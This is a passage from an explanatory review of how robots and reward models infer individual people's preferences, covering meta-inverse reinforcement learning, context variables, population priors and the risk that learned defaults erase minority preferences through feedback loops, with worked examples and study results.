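Types misrepresent people who fall between them. Suppose the safe type wants a screw drilled immediately 10% of the time and the efficient type 90% of the time. A new person wants it 60% of the time, perhaps because some of the screws are close to their hands. Each immediate drilling multiplies the odds of "efficient" by 9, and each delay divides them by 9. If the robot starts with even odds, then after six immediate drillings and four delays the odds are 81 to 1, so it is 98.8% sure that the person is efficient. If it then drills every screw immediately, it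 will be wrong four times in ten, and more data would make it more confident but no more accurate.

A belief over types can't represent a person who falls between them. A belief of 0.5 in each of two types means the person is entirely one or the other, and the robot doesn't know which. A factor vector can place the person in between, but it would still need a suitable feature to explain which screws they want drilled at once.

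Some of the methods above reduce this problem. Two-stage clustering lets a person belong to one group for the order of sub-tasks and another for the details. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes further and divides the observations into groups, each with its own simple reward function. One person could then prioritize safety with some screws and efficiency with others.

How much a robot loses by using types also depends on the task. In one simulated task that Nemlekar and colleagues studied, people could have any mix of two weights, but all the mixes led to only three kinds of behaviour, so a robot could use three types and lose nothing. In a kitchen with dozens of objects and shelves, people can differ in many more ways, and three types would hide most of those differences.

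As a compromise, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that future work could have the robot start with the closest type and then adjust to the individual. The 2023 assembly system already adjusts to the individual, but it starts from the person's own practice task instead of a type. Its results suggest that the adjustment matters at least as much as the starting point, since correcting the weights added 4.9 points of accuracy and starting from the practice task added 2.6.

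## How does meta-IRL learn a prior over reward functions?

Most of the methods so far that infer a reward function from people's actions rely on features a designer wrote by hand. But it is hard to list every feature that matters in a kitchen, and a robot can't learn people's preferences about a feature the designer forgot, such as how messy a tub is.

A neural network can learn its own features from camera images, but it may have hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, and a single demonstration is far too little data to determine them. If someone carries a tray around the edge of a carpet, the network could fit that path by memorising those exact squares of floor instead of learning to reward tiles, and what it learned would not help in another room.

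Meta-IRL trains on many IRL problems before it is given a new one. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) presented an early version called MandRIL, short for "Meta Reward and Intention Learning". MandRIL looks for initial network parameters from which a few demonstrations are enough to learn a good reward function. The Bayesian multitask method of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also shares information between demonstrations, but MandRIL trains specifically to adapt to new tasks.

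### Maximum-entropy IRL

MandRIL builds on an approach that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to model how people drive and find their way. It applies the Boltzmann-rational formula, with β = 1, to whole sequences of actions instead of single choices:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible sequence, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a sequence e times as likely. If actions have uncertain effects, the formula also includes the probabilities of those effects.

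The loss is low when the reward function makes the demonstrations probable:

L(θ) = −(average of log p(τ) over the demonstrations)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. To reduce the loss, a program needs its gradient, which has a simple form:

∇L(θ) = (effect of θ on each reward) × (expected visits − demonstrated visits)

The expected visits are how often someone with the current reward function would pass through each state and take each action there, and the demonstrated visits are how often the person actually did. Moving against the gradient raises the reward of states the person visited more often than expected.

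Suppose a person can cross a room over a tile or a carpet square. The reward for each is a separate parameter that starts at 0, so the model assigns each a probability of 0.5. In the demonstration, the person uses the tile. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the observed use, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the tile and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the carpet. A step of size 1 against the gradient raises the tile's reward to 0.5 and lowers the carpet's to −0.5. The model now assigns the tile a probability of 0.73.

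With enough data, such steps can reveal people's preferences in detail. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. But a household robot that has just met someone might have seen them walk across the room only once.

### Learning where to start

MandRIL's training has an inner step, which practises learning a task from a few demonstrations, and an outer step, which improves the starting point:

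1. Take a training task and split its demonstrations into two sets.
2. Start from the shared parameters θ and adapt them to the first set: φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ).
3. Measure the loss of the adapted parameters on the second set, L_test(φ).
4. Do this for several tasks, then change θ to reduce the sum of those losses: θ ← θ − η∇ΣL_test(φ).

The step sizes α and η control how far the parameters move at each update. For a new task, the robot needs only the inner step, which it can repeat several times. This method applies a general technique called *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) to IRL.

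Ordinary pre-training also uses data from many tasks, but it reduces the loss at θ, so it moves towards a single reward function that suits every task as well as possible. MandRIL reduces the loss after one or a few steps from θ, so θ can give poor predictions as long as those steps turn it into a good reward function. Testing on the second set also matters, because a network that had only memorised the first path would do badly there.

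### Why the outer step is expensive

Computing even the inner gradient requires the expected visits to each state. To find these, the program calculates how someone with the current reward function would behave, then how often that behaviour leads to each state. It has to repeat this whenever the reward function changes, so each training task needs at least two such calculations per update.

The outer step also needs to know how a change in θ would change φ. With one parameter, the outer gradient is

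(1 − α × L″_train(θ)) × L′_test(φ)

where L′ is the slope of the loss and L″ is its curvature. The curvature depends on how the expected visits would shift if the rewards changed. Making one tile slightly more attractive, for instance, can alter the best route through the whole room. With many parameters, the bracket becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each of them.

These calculations require known dynamics, meaning that the program must have the probability of every possible result of every action. That is realistic on a grid, where "move left" leads to the square on the left, but much less so for a robot arm reaching around a person in a cluttered kitchen. Xu and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

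### Why a starting point acts as a prior

A robot that learns a reward function in only a few gradient steps can't move far from its initial parameters θ, so it favours reward functions near θ. In a simple case, this is exactly equivalent to using a Bayesian prior.

Suppose a preference is a single number, such as how high someone likes a robot to carry a cup. The starting point is θ = 2, but the person's demonstration points to d = 7. The loss is ½(φ − d)², so its slope at the start is 2 − 7 = −5. With α = 0.2, one step gives

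φ = 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3

Now take a Bayesian robot with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, prior that has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. It treats the demonstration as a measurement of the person's preference with a noise variance of 1. The most probable value is the average of 2 and 7, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance:

(4 × 2 + 1 × 7) / (4 + 1) = 3

The two robots reach the same answer. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, explain that for a quadratic loss like this one the match holds for any number of steps. Here, k steps correspond to a prior variance of (1 − α)^(−k) − 1:

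| Steps | Robot's estimate | Matching prior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 5.36 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 6.94 | 85.7 |

So the more steps the robot takes, the less the prior restrains it. After 20 steps, it has almost forgotten where it started.

MandRIL learns the centre of its prior from other tasks, but the prior's width depends largely on the step size and number of steps the designer chooses. A robot could therefore update too little on preferences that vary a lot between people, or too much on ones that hardly vary. Grant and colleagues point out that meta-learning could also set how far each parameter moves and which parameters should move together.

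A Gaussian also has only one peak. Suppose half of all people want the cup carried at height 0 and half at height 10. Training would put the starting point at 5, and one step that closes a fifth of the gap to a demonstration at 10 would move the robot only to 6, a height nobody wants. A robot that instead kept a probability for each of the two types would become almost certain of the correct height. Ordinary pre-training would also start at 5 here, so meta-learning can only have an advantage over it in richer models, where the starting point also affects what a few steps can change.

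For deep networks, the match with a Gaussian prior is only approximate. Xu and colleagues call the approximation coarse and say the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the most probable ones. MandRIL also produces a single reward function, so a robot using it would have no measure of how uncertain that function is.

### Tests on game maps and in simulated houses

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a set of maps made with pictures from the video game *StarCraft*. Each map is a grid of 400 squares, with one object as the goal and two as obstacles. The network receives only an image of the map and has to assign a reward to every square.

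After learning from demonstrations on one map, the network had to score a second map with the same objects in different places, so memorising the demonstrated path did not help. The researchers trained it on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 32 others, measuring how much reward a planner lost by following the learned reward function instead of the true one.

MandRIL lost much less than the other methods when it had fewer than 10 demonstrations, even with objects it had never seen in training. A network trained from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Two methods that fed the demonstrations into a network as an extra input, instead of using them to change its parameters, did well on the first map but poorly on the second.

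Pre-training on all the tasks was worse than starting from scratch, possibly because an object is more often an obstacle than a goal. A network trained to suit every task at once might learn to avoid all objects, and then have to unlearn this for each new goal.

The second test used simulated houses. In navigation tasks, an agent had to reach an object or a room. In the harder pick-and-place tasks, it had to fetch an object and take it somewhere else. Each method received five demonstrations, and the table shows how often the resulting behaviour succeeded:

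| Method | Pick-and-place | Navigation | Pick-and-place, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Trained from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before the demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| Copying actions, with no reward function | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

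MandRIL's advantage over training from scratch was about 10 points for pick-and-place but only 3 for navigation. Training from scratch performed well because the network still received every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average, while learning each task. The images also labelled every object by type, which made the vision problem easier.

The fourth row shows how this prior differs from the population prior in the cheese example. The population prior gave a sensible guess before the person had done anything. MandRIL's starting point is a poor guess by itself, but it is useful because it adapts quickly. No single guess could have been right for many of these tasks, because they all had different goals.

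MandRIL also did better when it took more inner steps at test time than in training. In SpriteWorld, it trained with one or three steps, but its results kept improving up to 20. In the cup example, 20 steps would remove nearly all of the prior's effect. A likely explanation is that the network keeps useful visual features from training even when its rewards change a lot. The cup example can't represent this because it has only one number.

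### Different goals are not different people

In the MandRIL paper, a program created each task by choosing a goal and generated the demonstrations from a known reward function, so the paper contains no data about how people differ, even though its title refers to a prior over intent.

In SpriteWorld, demonstrators incurred a penalty of 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for a grass square and 1 for a dirt square. The preference for dirt over grass is the closest thing in SpriteWorld to a personal preference. The network had to infer which object the demonstrator wanted to reach, but the terrain preferences were the same for every demonstrator and task.

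To learn a population prior, the designer would have to treat each person as a separate task. The training data would then consist of demonstrations of the same job by many people, with enough from each person to fill both sets. If some people avoided the carpet and others didn't, the outer loss would favour a starting point from which one walk across the room is enough to infer which group a person belongs to.

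That would be harder than SpriteWorld in at least one respect, because a path usually makes its destination obvious, but a preference about the route may affect only a few steps. People are also less consistent than a program with fixed costs, so the second set of demonstrations might differ from the first for reasons unrelated to preference.

### Inferring a hidden context

MandRIL requires demonstrations grouped by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, which can learn from unlabeled demonstrations of a mix of tasks.

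PEMIRL gives each demonstration a hidden *context variable*, m, which stands for whatever makes its reward function different from the others. One network, q(m | τ), estimates m from a demonstration τ. Another, f(s, a, m), gives the reward for taking action a in state s in that context. To adapt to a new demonstrator, the robot passes one demonstration through the first network and uses the resulting m in the second, without changing any parameters.

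m works much like a factor vector if it is a list of numbers, and like a type if it can take only a few values. PEMIRL infers m from a sequence of actions, whereas collaborative filtering uses a set of ratings.

The danger is that the reward network could simply ignore m and learn one average reward function for everybody. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add a term for the *mutual information* between m and behaviour:

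I(m; τ) = average of [log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

The mutual information I measures how much someone's behaviour reveals about their context, m. Suppose half of all cooks want cheese first and half want sauce first, and m records which. If the learned reward ignores m, simulated cooks behave the same way in both contexts, so watching one reveals nothing about m and I = 0. If each context always leads to a different order, watching a cook make one pizza is enough to identify m, and I = 1 bit. If watching identifies m correctly 80% of the time, I = 0.28 bits. Training increases I while also requiring the simulated behaviour to match the demonstrations.

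This term ensures that m has an effect, but m may not represent a preference. In a real kitchen, the clearest difference between two sets of demonstrations might be that some people are left-handed or have a full top shelf. PEMIRL could encode that difference in m instead of a preference, and unlabelled data would not reveal the mistake.

PEMIRL also doesn't need to know the dynamics in advance. It trains a policy, π, to act like the demonstrators, and a classifier to tell the two apart:

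D = exp(f(s, a, m)) / (exp(f(s, a, m)) + π(a | s, m))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from a demonstrator rather than the policy. To classify well, f has to be high for steps the demonstrators take more often than the policy does. The policy is then trained to take steps that D rates as likely to be a demonstrator's, and the process repeats. Samples of the policy's behaviour replace MandRIL's exact calculation of expected visits, but collecting them requires running the policy in the training environments.

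### Why infer a reward instead of copying?

In four simulated tasks, PEMIRL did about as well from one demonstration as methods that copy behaviour without learning a reward function. The results differed when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In a maze, they moved a barrier to the other side. They also disabled and shortened two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant", so it had to find a new way to walk.

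| Total reward (higher is better) | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Best copying method in each test | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy, trained on one reward function for all tasks | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert trained on the true reward | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The policies trained by copying kept heading for the old gap in the barrier. PEMIRL's reward function represented the destination, so a new policy could find another way there by trial and error. A household robot would need to adapt in the same way when someone buys a new cupboard, or when it has to do with one arm a job that a person does with two.

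As with MandRIL, though, the contexts were goals, such as a position in the maze or a direction to walk. The demonstrators were programs already trained to maximise the true reward.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to large groups. In a *mean-field* model, each person responds to how the whole group is distributed rather than to each individual. For instance, a taxi driver might avoid an area because it is full of empty taxis. Without such a model, the robot could mistake the driver's reaction to the other taxis for a personal dislike of the area.

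In three simulated problems, the method matched the demonstrators' behaviour more closely than two earlier methods that had no context variable. Chen and colleagues then applied it to a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens. They gave the context variable m two possible values, assuming it would capture preferences such as longer or shorter trips. In one setting, the learned policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.8%, about 13 cents a ride, while serving 0.4% fewer passengers.

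Of the context-variable tests, this one comes closest to learning how people differ, because its records came from real drivers. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether m matched anything the drivers wanted or helped predict a new driver's choices. They also calculated profit with a function that depended on m, so the gain is weak evidence that the two contexts are real.

### When the robot can't practise in other kitchens

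MandRIL and PEMIRL both need access to the training environments, either to calculate what people would do there or to practise. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, argue that this is often impractical. A company might have recordings of cleaning in hundreds of homes, but it can't easily recreate the homes. Their method, MPG, uses recordings of other tasks and practises only in the environment where the robot will work. Its reward has two parts:

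reward = d(s, a) + λ × [p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d, comes from a classifier that takes a demonstration and a single step and predicts whether the step fits the demonstrated task. It trains on matching pairs, mismatched pairs from different tasks, and the robot's own attempts, which are labeled as mismatches.

The second part helps when the robot strays from anything the demonstrator did, where the classifier may reject every action without indicating which would be better. The function p estimates how many steps the robot is from a state in the demonstrations, and the robot receives a reward for getting closer. Liu and Zhang set each step of distance to 0.001 and λ to 100, so a step closer earns a reward of up to 0.1.

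They compared MPG with nine other methods on nine simulated tasks, such as opening drawers and stacking blocks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of each task. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, and its success rate was on average 24.7 percentage points higher than that of the best other method for each task. PEMIRL succeeded only 11.0% of the time.

That comparison disadvantages PEMIRL, which had to learn many tasks within a fixed training budget while most of the other methods had to learn only one. Liu and Zhang also gave the other methods an advantage by pretraining their policies to copy the demonstrations, which they could not do for PEMIRL because its policy depends on m. Still, for a robot that serves only one household, the same budget constraint is a reason to avoid general training, unless a manufacturer can spread the cost over many robots.

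Data from other tasks helped MPG. Without them, it usually did about as well as with the distance reward alone. In block stacking, success improved as the number of other tasks rose from two to four, then levelled off. Learning people's tastes may require more varied data, since these tasks came from similar simulations and scripted or planned demonstrations.

MPG lacks one of the main benefits of PEMIRL. It learns its reward function together with the robot's policy, and Liu and Zhang say the reward function can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. If the kitchen changed, the robot might have to learn the reward function again.

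### A starting point for people's tastes

The clearest use of meta-learning on differences between real people comes from language models. *One Adapts to Any* treats each user as a separate task. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, represents a user's reward function as a weighted sum of shared basis rewards, as LoRe and PReF do. What it adds is a learned starting point, w₀, for the weights:

w_u = w₀ − α∇L_u(w₀)

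L_u is the loss on the few choices user u has made between pairs of replies. The outer step improves w₀ and the basis rewards by testing each user's adapted weights on choices the inner step didn't use. With two basis rewards, a new user's data has to determine only two numbers instead of every parameter of a network, and adding more basis rewards brought no clear improvement.

The table shows how often several methods predicted new users' choices in two of the datasets that the researchers behind LoRe had used:

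| Method | PRISM conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of each user | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older base model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most of the other methods used the older base model, so the fourth row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the new method beat the next-best method by only 0.4 points on each dataset of real people's choices.

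Removing the meta-learning and fitting each user's weights independently lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is below the accuracy of one reward function for everyone. With so little data, a personal reward function did better than a shared one only if the fitting had a good starting point, and then only slightly.

A starting point that works well on average may still suit unusual people badly, just as the population prior in the pizza example was slow to recognise someone who wanted cheese first. Meta Reward Modeling therefore gives more weight in training to users whose choices remain hard to predict after the inner step:

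weighted loss = L / (1 + exp(−(L − t) / 0.5)) 

where L is a user's loss on the choices held back for testing and t is the middle loss in the current batch of users. If t is 0.6, a user with a loss of 1.1 gets a weight of 0.73 and a user with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.27.

This weighting had a modest effect. For the tenth of new PRISM users whose choices were hardest to predict, accuracy was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. PRISM users had only about six conversations each, half of them reserved for testing, so some will land in this group by bad luck. Accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing therefore doesn't mean the method learned the opposite of what these people wanted. The data can't distinguish the unlucky users from those with unusual tastes or those who chose inconsistently.

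## Does a prior learned from other people help a new person, and when does it mislead?

Types, factor vectors and meta-learning all rely on data from earlier people being useful for learning a new person's preferences. Most experiments on meta-IRL can't test this, because their tasks differed only in goals that a program had chosen. A proper test needs data in which the differences between tasks come from people.

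### Sorting cooks by how they make a salad

In *Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data*, Chen (2023) collected such data in a real kitchen, without a robot. Seventeen people aged 19 to 82 each made five salads and five peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Chen asked them to work as they would at home, so the order of their steps was an implicit signal.

For the salads, one program compressed each sequence of steps into two numbers, and another sorted the results into five groups. In one group, for example, cooks prepared the vegetables before the dressing, while in another they worked on both in parallel. Chen then compared three ways of predicting a cook's next step. The table also includes results for 100,000 salads that a program simulated from an older set of 50 filmed ones.

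| Model | Real salads | Simulated salads |
|---|---|---|
| One network for everyone | 80.8% | 72.3% |
| A separate network for each group | 94.9% | 77.3% |
| Meta-learning, tested on groups left out of training | 68.3% | 62.7% |

The 14-point gain from using groups suggests that other people's data are more useful when the model separates people who work differently. But the gain may be smaller for a cook the model has never seen. Chen set aside 20% of the data for testing and doesn't report keeping each person's salads together, so the networks may have trained on other salads by the same cooks. That would have helped a lot, since ten of the 17 people made all five salads in the style of a single group. Chen also doesn't say whether the program chose a network from the steps so far or from the whole salad, which would include the step it had to predict.

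The meta-learning model had a harder test because it had to predict the steps of groups it had never seen. It also used a simpler kind of network, so its low score is weak evidence against meta-learning itself.

### How much a head start is worth

A robot may recover quickly even if its first guess about someone is wrong. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. A large neural network, trained on many partners, takes up to 50 recent steps as input and produces a table with a score for each combination of object and location. A much simpler program then updates the table. If the robot puts a bowl on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom one, the program lowers the score for "bowl, top shelf" by a fixed amount and raises the score for "bowl, bottom shelf" by the same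 amount.

Such a correction is an implicit signal if the person only wants the bowl in the right place. No people took part in the experiments. Newman and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 simulated preferences and tested it on 100 others. Before any updates, it chose the right location 77% of the time with five objects and five locations, and 41% of the time with 25 of each. A simple linear model trained on the same population was right 67% and 29% of the time, respectively.

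In the largest task, each update took about 1,250 arithmetic operations. Retraining the large network took about 400 million operations and was about as accurate. A linear model that started with no population data was still less accurate after 20 rounds.

The researchers gave each simulated partner a different preference halfway through the 20 rounds to imitate changing tastes. Every method got worse. Theirs lost the least accuracy at first, but the retrained network recovered faster in the largest task. The simulated partners corrected every mistake, which busy people might not do.

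A prior can also reduce the amount of explicit feedback a robot needs. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used meta-learning to train a reward function on comparisons between short clips of robot behaviour. After training on ten tasks, the method learned new ones, such as closing a window, with a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE, which had no such training, had used in earlier work. The robot still succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the six new tasks.

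This result doesn't show that one person's preferences help predict another's, because the prior came from other tasks and a program answered the questions. Hejna and Sadigh ran small tests with real people, and in one of them the prior seems to have hindered the robot. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward function encouraged it to grasp the handle first. The researchers expect learning from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

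### What carries over from one person to another

Schrum (2023), in *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, used human teachers to test what a system can learn from other people. Participants taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball by turning a steering wheel to show how it should steer. Because people often turn the wheel too far, not far enough or too late, Schrum had 76 people correct a fixed set of drives for which a planning program had already computed the right steering. A neural network learned a short vector describing each person's habits and used it to improve that person's corrections.

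Another 42 people then did the same drives and taught three cars each. The network reduced the errors in their corrections by 38%, compared with 55% for the people whose data it was trained on. The car that used the network reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the one that learned from the corrections unchanged, and 2.6 times as often as the one that copied whole demonstrations.

Schrum also retrained the cars after swapping each person's vector for a randomly chosen participant's. On average, the cars then finished 22.2 units from the ball instead of 20.4. The cars that took corrections at face value had finished 24.8 units away, so using a stranger's vector preserved more than half of the benefit. The network had probably also learned to fix mistakes that most people make. The cars tended to do worse the more a stranger's vector differed from the person's own.

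People in this study deliberately gave corrections to teach, and the vector describes how they teach, not what they want. The method treats any departure from the planned route as an error, so it would remove a person's preference for a wide margin around obstacles. Schrum lists distinguishing preferences from errors as future work.

*MAVERIC*, from the same dissertation, uses ten minutes of a person's ordinary driving in a simulator as its implicit signal. After training on 30 people, it described each of 24 new drivers with three numbers. It matched their speed with 94% accuracy and four other measures of driving style with 80% to 92% accuracy. But more than a fifth of these drivers preferred a car that drove more aggressively than one that copied them, and more than a quarter preferred one that drove more cautiously. Basu and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between how people drive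 and how they want a car to drive.

The experiment didn't include a version trained only on the new driver's own data, so it can't show how much the other 30 people's data helped. More conscientious drivers tended to rate the cautious car more highly than the one that copied them, which suggests that data about other people could also be used to adjust a car's initial driving style to a new driver's personality. But the study tested many correlations on only 24 people, so this finding needs to be confirmed.

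How much a prior can help also depends on how much people have in common. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, an ELSP news release about a study of how people want robots to move during household tasks, reports that preferences should be highly individualised. If so, a robot would learn little about a new person from other people's data, whatever method it used.

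### The cost of an unusual preference

In the pizza example, one person in ten wanted cheese first. With β = 1, each reach for the cheese multiplied the odds in favour of that preference by e. If a share p of the population has a preference, the robot starts to favour it when the number of consistent choices exceeds

ln((1 − p) / p) / β

The middle columns of this table show the smallest whole number that is large enough:

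| People who want cheese first | Choices in a row, β = 1 | Choices in a row, β = 0.1 | Average choices with slips, β = 1 | Average choices with slips, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 22 | 6.5 | 440 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 46 | 10.8 | 920 |

The last two columns are more realistic if β describes the person correctly. At β = 1, someone who wants cheese first still reaches for the sauce 27% of the time, and each slip cancels out one reach for the cheese. Cheese choices therefore gain a lead of only 0.46 per pizza on average, so a lead of three takes about 6.5 pizzas. At β = 0.1, the person reaches for the cheese only 52.5% of the time, and the necessary lead of 22 takes about 440 pizzas, or more than eight years at one pizza a week.

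The prior still helps with most people. After one pizza, a robot that uses it guesses "sauce first" for everyone and is right about 90 people in 100. A robot that starts by treating both orders as equally likely relies on the single reach it has seen and is right about 73. But the robot with the learned prior is wrong about all ten people who want cheese first, while the other is right about seven of them.

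After three pizzas, the robot with the population prior is right about 92% of people overall but only 39% of the minority who want cheese first. With an even prior, both figures are 82%. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would make the population prior look like a clear improvement and hide the lower accuracy for the minority.

One remedy is a *wider prior*, meaning one closer to even, which helps the robot with unusual people but causes more mistakes about typical ones. If the designer raises the prior on "cheese first" from 0.1 to 0.3, one reach for the cheese is enough for the robot to favour "cheese first". But the robot then misjudges every sauce-first person who reaches for the cheese, and its accuracy after one pizza falls from 90% to 73%.

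A well-chosen probe can help both groups. Suppose the robot asks which ingredient should go first, and people answer correctly 95% of the time. One answer multiplies the odds of the preference it indicates by 19, about as much as three reaches at β = 1 or 29 at β = 0.1. The answer "cheese" raises the probability of the one-in-ten preference from 0.1 to 0.68, so the robot can follow whichever answer it gets and be right for 95% of the people in each group.

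### People unlike anyone in the data

One of Chen's cooks made all five salads without cheese or dressing and was the only member of that group, so the data would have lacked the group without this participant. A household robot will also meet people whose preferences are missing from its training data, which Newman and colleagues raise as an ethical problem with pretraining.

If a robot sets its prior equal to the share of earlier people with each preference, one that nobody had starts at 0. Bayes' rule then keeps it at 0, however many times the person acts on it. A simple fix, *Laplace's rule*, sets the prior to

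(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of people with the preference out of n. If none of 50 people wanted cheese first, the prior is 1/52 instead of 0, and four reaches for the cheese in a row are enough for the robot to favour it at β = 1.

This works only if the person's preference is on the robot's list. To allow for other preferences, the robot can reserve some probability for a person who fits no known type, as Choi and Kim's method does.

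An erratic person can look the same, though. Two of the 17 cooks spread their five salads over three groups, and the data can't show whether they have a preference that the groups don't capture or no settled preference. Choosing questions carefully may not help either. Abdo and colleagues' robot asks about pairs of objects that earlier users disagreed about, so nothing would lead it to ask about a difference that none of those users had shown.

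The opposite mistake is to match someone to the wrong pattern. This can lead to *negative transfer*, where data from elsewhere make the results worse than they would be without it. Ordinary pre-training had this effect in MandRIL's simulated houses. Swapping the vectors in Schrum's study did not, because the cars still did better than those that took corrections at face value.

In Chen's simulated salads, networks trained on a single group predicted only 44% to 57% of steps, apparently when tested on salads from every group, while the network trained on everyone predicted 72%. A robot that put a cook in the wrong group could therefore do worse than one that ignored groups.

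### When a robot's default becomes data

Once many homes have robots, the way people's kitchens are arranged will partly reflect where the robots put things. Suppose a robot puts the honey where most people keep it, and the owner would prefer it elsewhere but doesn't bother to move it. If the manufacturer later collects data from this kitchen, it will count the owner as someone who likes the honey there. A new customer's robot will then start with a stronger prior for the same place.

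A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose 40% of people want cheese first, and the robot starts by bringing the sauce. Each correction counts as one choice at β = 1. After each correction, half of the people still objecting give up and accept the robot's order, and the manufacturer records them as wanting sauce first. Each generation of robots takes its prior from the records of the one before:

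| Generation | Prior on "cheese first" | Corrections needed | Share recorded as "cheese first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 1 | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 2 | 10% |
| Third | 10% | 3 | 5% |
| Fourth | 5% | 3 | 5% |

The recorded share then stays at 5%, although 40% of people still want cheese first. Keeping the older data would slow the decline.

The evidence for such loops comes from recommender systems, not robots. These systems often show *popularity bias*, recommending popular items more than a user's own tastes justify. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) found that many algorithms recommended mostly popular films even to people who preferred obscure ones. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that one form of collaborative filtering recommended only films from the most popular category,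 even to the users with the most niche tastes.

Other researchers have simulated recommender systems that learn from data influenced by their own earlier recommendations. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, found that popularity bias grew, the system's representation of users' tastes shifted, and users' experiences became more alike. These effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a 20-round simulation with film ratings and warns that the majority's preferences could come to dominate the minority's.

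*A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes simulations in which some algorithms reinforced popularity bias over time and others reduced it. It also notes that few studies have examined the problem in real use.

A kitchen robot could create a stronger feedback loop than a film site, because an owner who disagrees with its choices has to move things back, while a viewer can just pick another film. But moving an item back is much clearer evidence of a preference than ignoring a recommendation.

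A manufacturer could reduce the problem by recording whether the robot or the owner chose each place, and giving less weight to defaults that nobody changed. It could also vary the default. Suppose half the robots start with the sauce and half with the cheese, and half of the people who get the wrong order change it. If 20% of owners with a sauce-first robot and 30% of owners with a cheese-first robot change the order, the manufacturer can infer that 40% of owners want cheese first and 60% want sauce first, as long as both groups are equally willing to object. But 50% of owners would initially get the order they don't want, compared with 40% if every robot started with the sauce.

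### Letting the person's own choices take over

With enough consistent choices, a person's own data will outweigh any prior that gives their actual preference a nonzero probability, provided the robot can represent that preference and has a reasonable model of how the person chooses. But if the preference later changes, the person's old choices can slow the robot's learning. If someone has started 100 pizzas with sauce and then switches to starting with cheese, a robot that began with an even prior and weights all choices equally will need to see 101 cheese-first pizzas before it favours the new preference.

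The robot could give older choices less weight. If it multiplies the weight of all earlier choices by 0.9 whenever it sees a new one, the total weight can't exceed 10. At β = 1, the robot would then favour the new preference after seven pizzas.

A robot that forgets too quickly can also fail to learn an uncommon preference if the population prior keeps its full weight. If the robot halves the weight of earlier choices with each new choice, the total weight of all choices stays below 2. A preference shared by one in ten people needs a total of more than ln 9, or about 2.2, to outweigh the prior. The robot would therefore never favour "cheese first" for someone with that preference, even if they reached for the cheese every time. To avoid this, it would have to forget more slowly or reduce the weight of the prior as well.

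Newman and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it uses the population data only to set the initial scores, and its updates don't pull the scores back towards those initial values. This also leaves the robot less protected against accidental corrections. If someone absent-mindedly puts a bowl on the wrong shelf, the scores change as much as they would for a deliberate correction, and stay changed until the person corrects the robot again.

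## How should a robot act on an uncertain guess about a preference?

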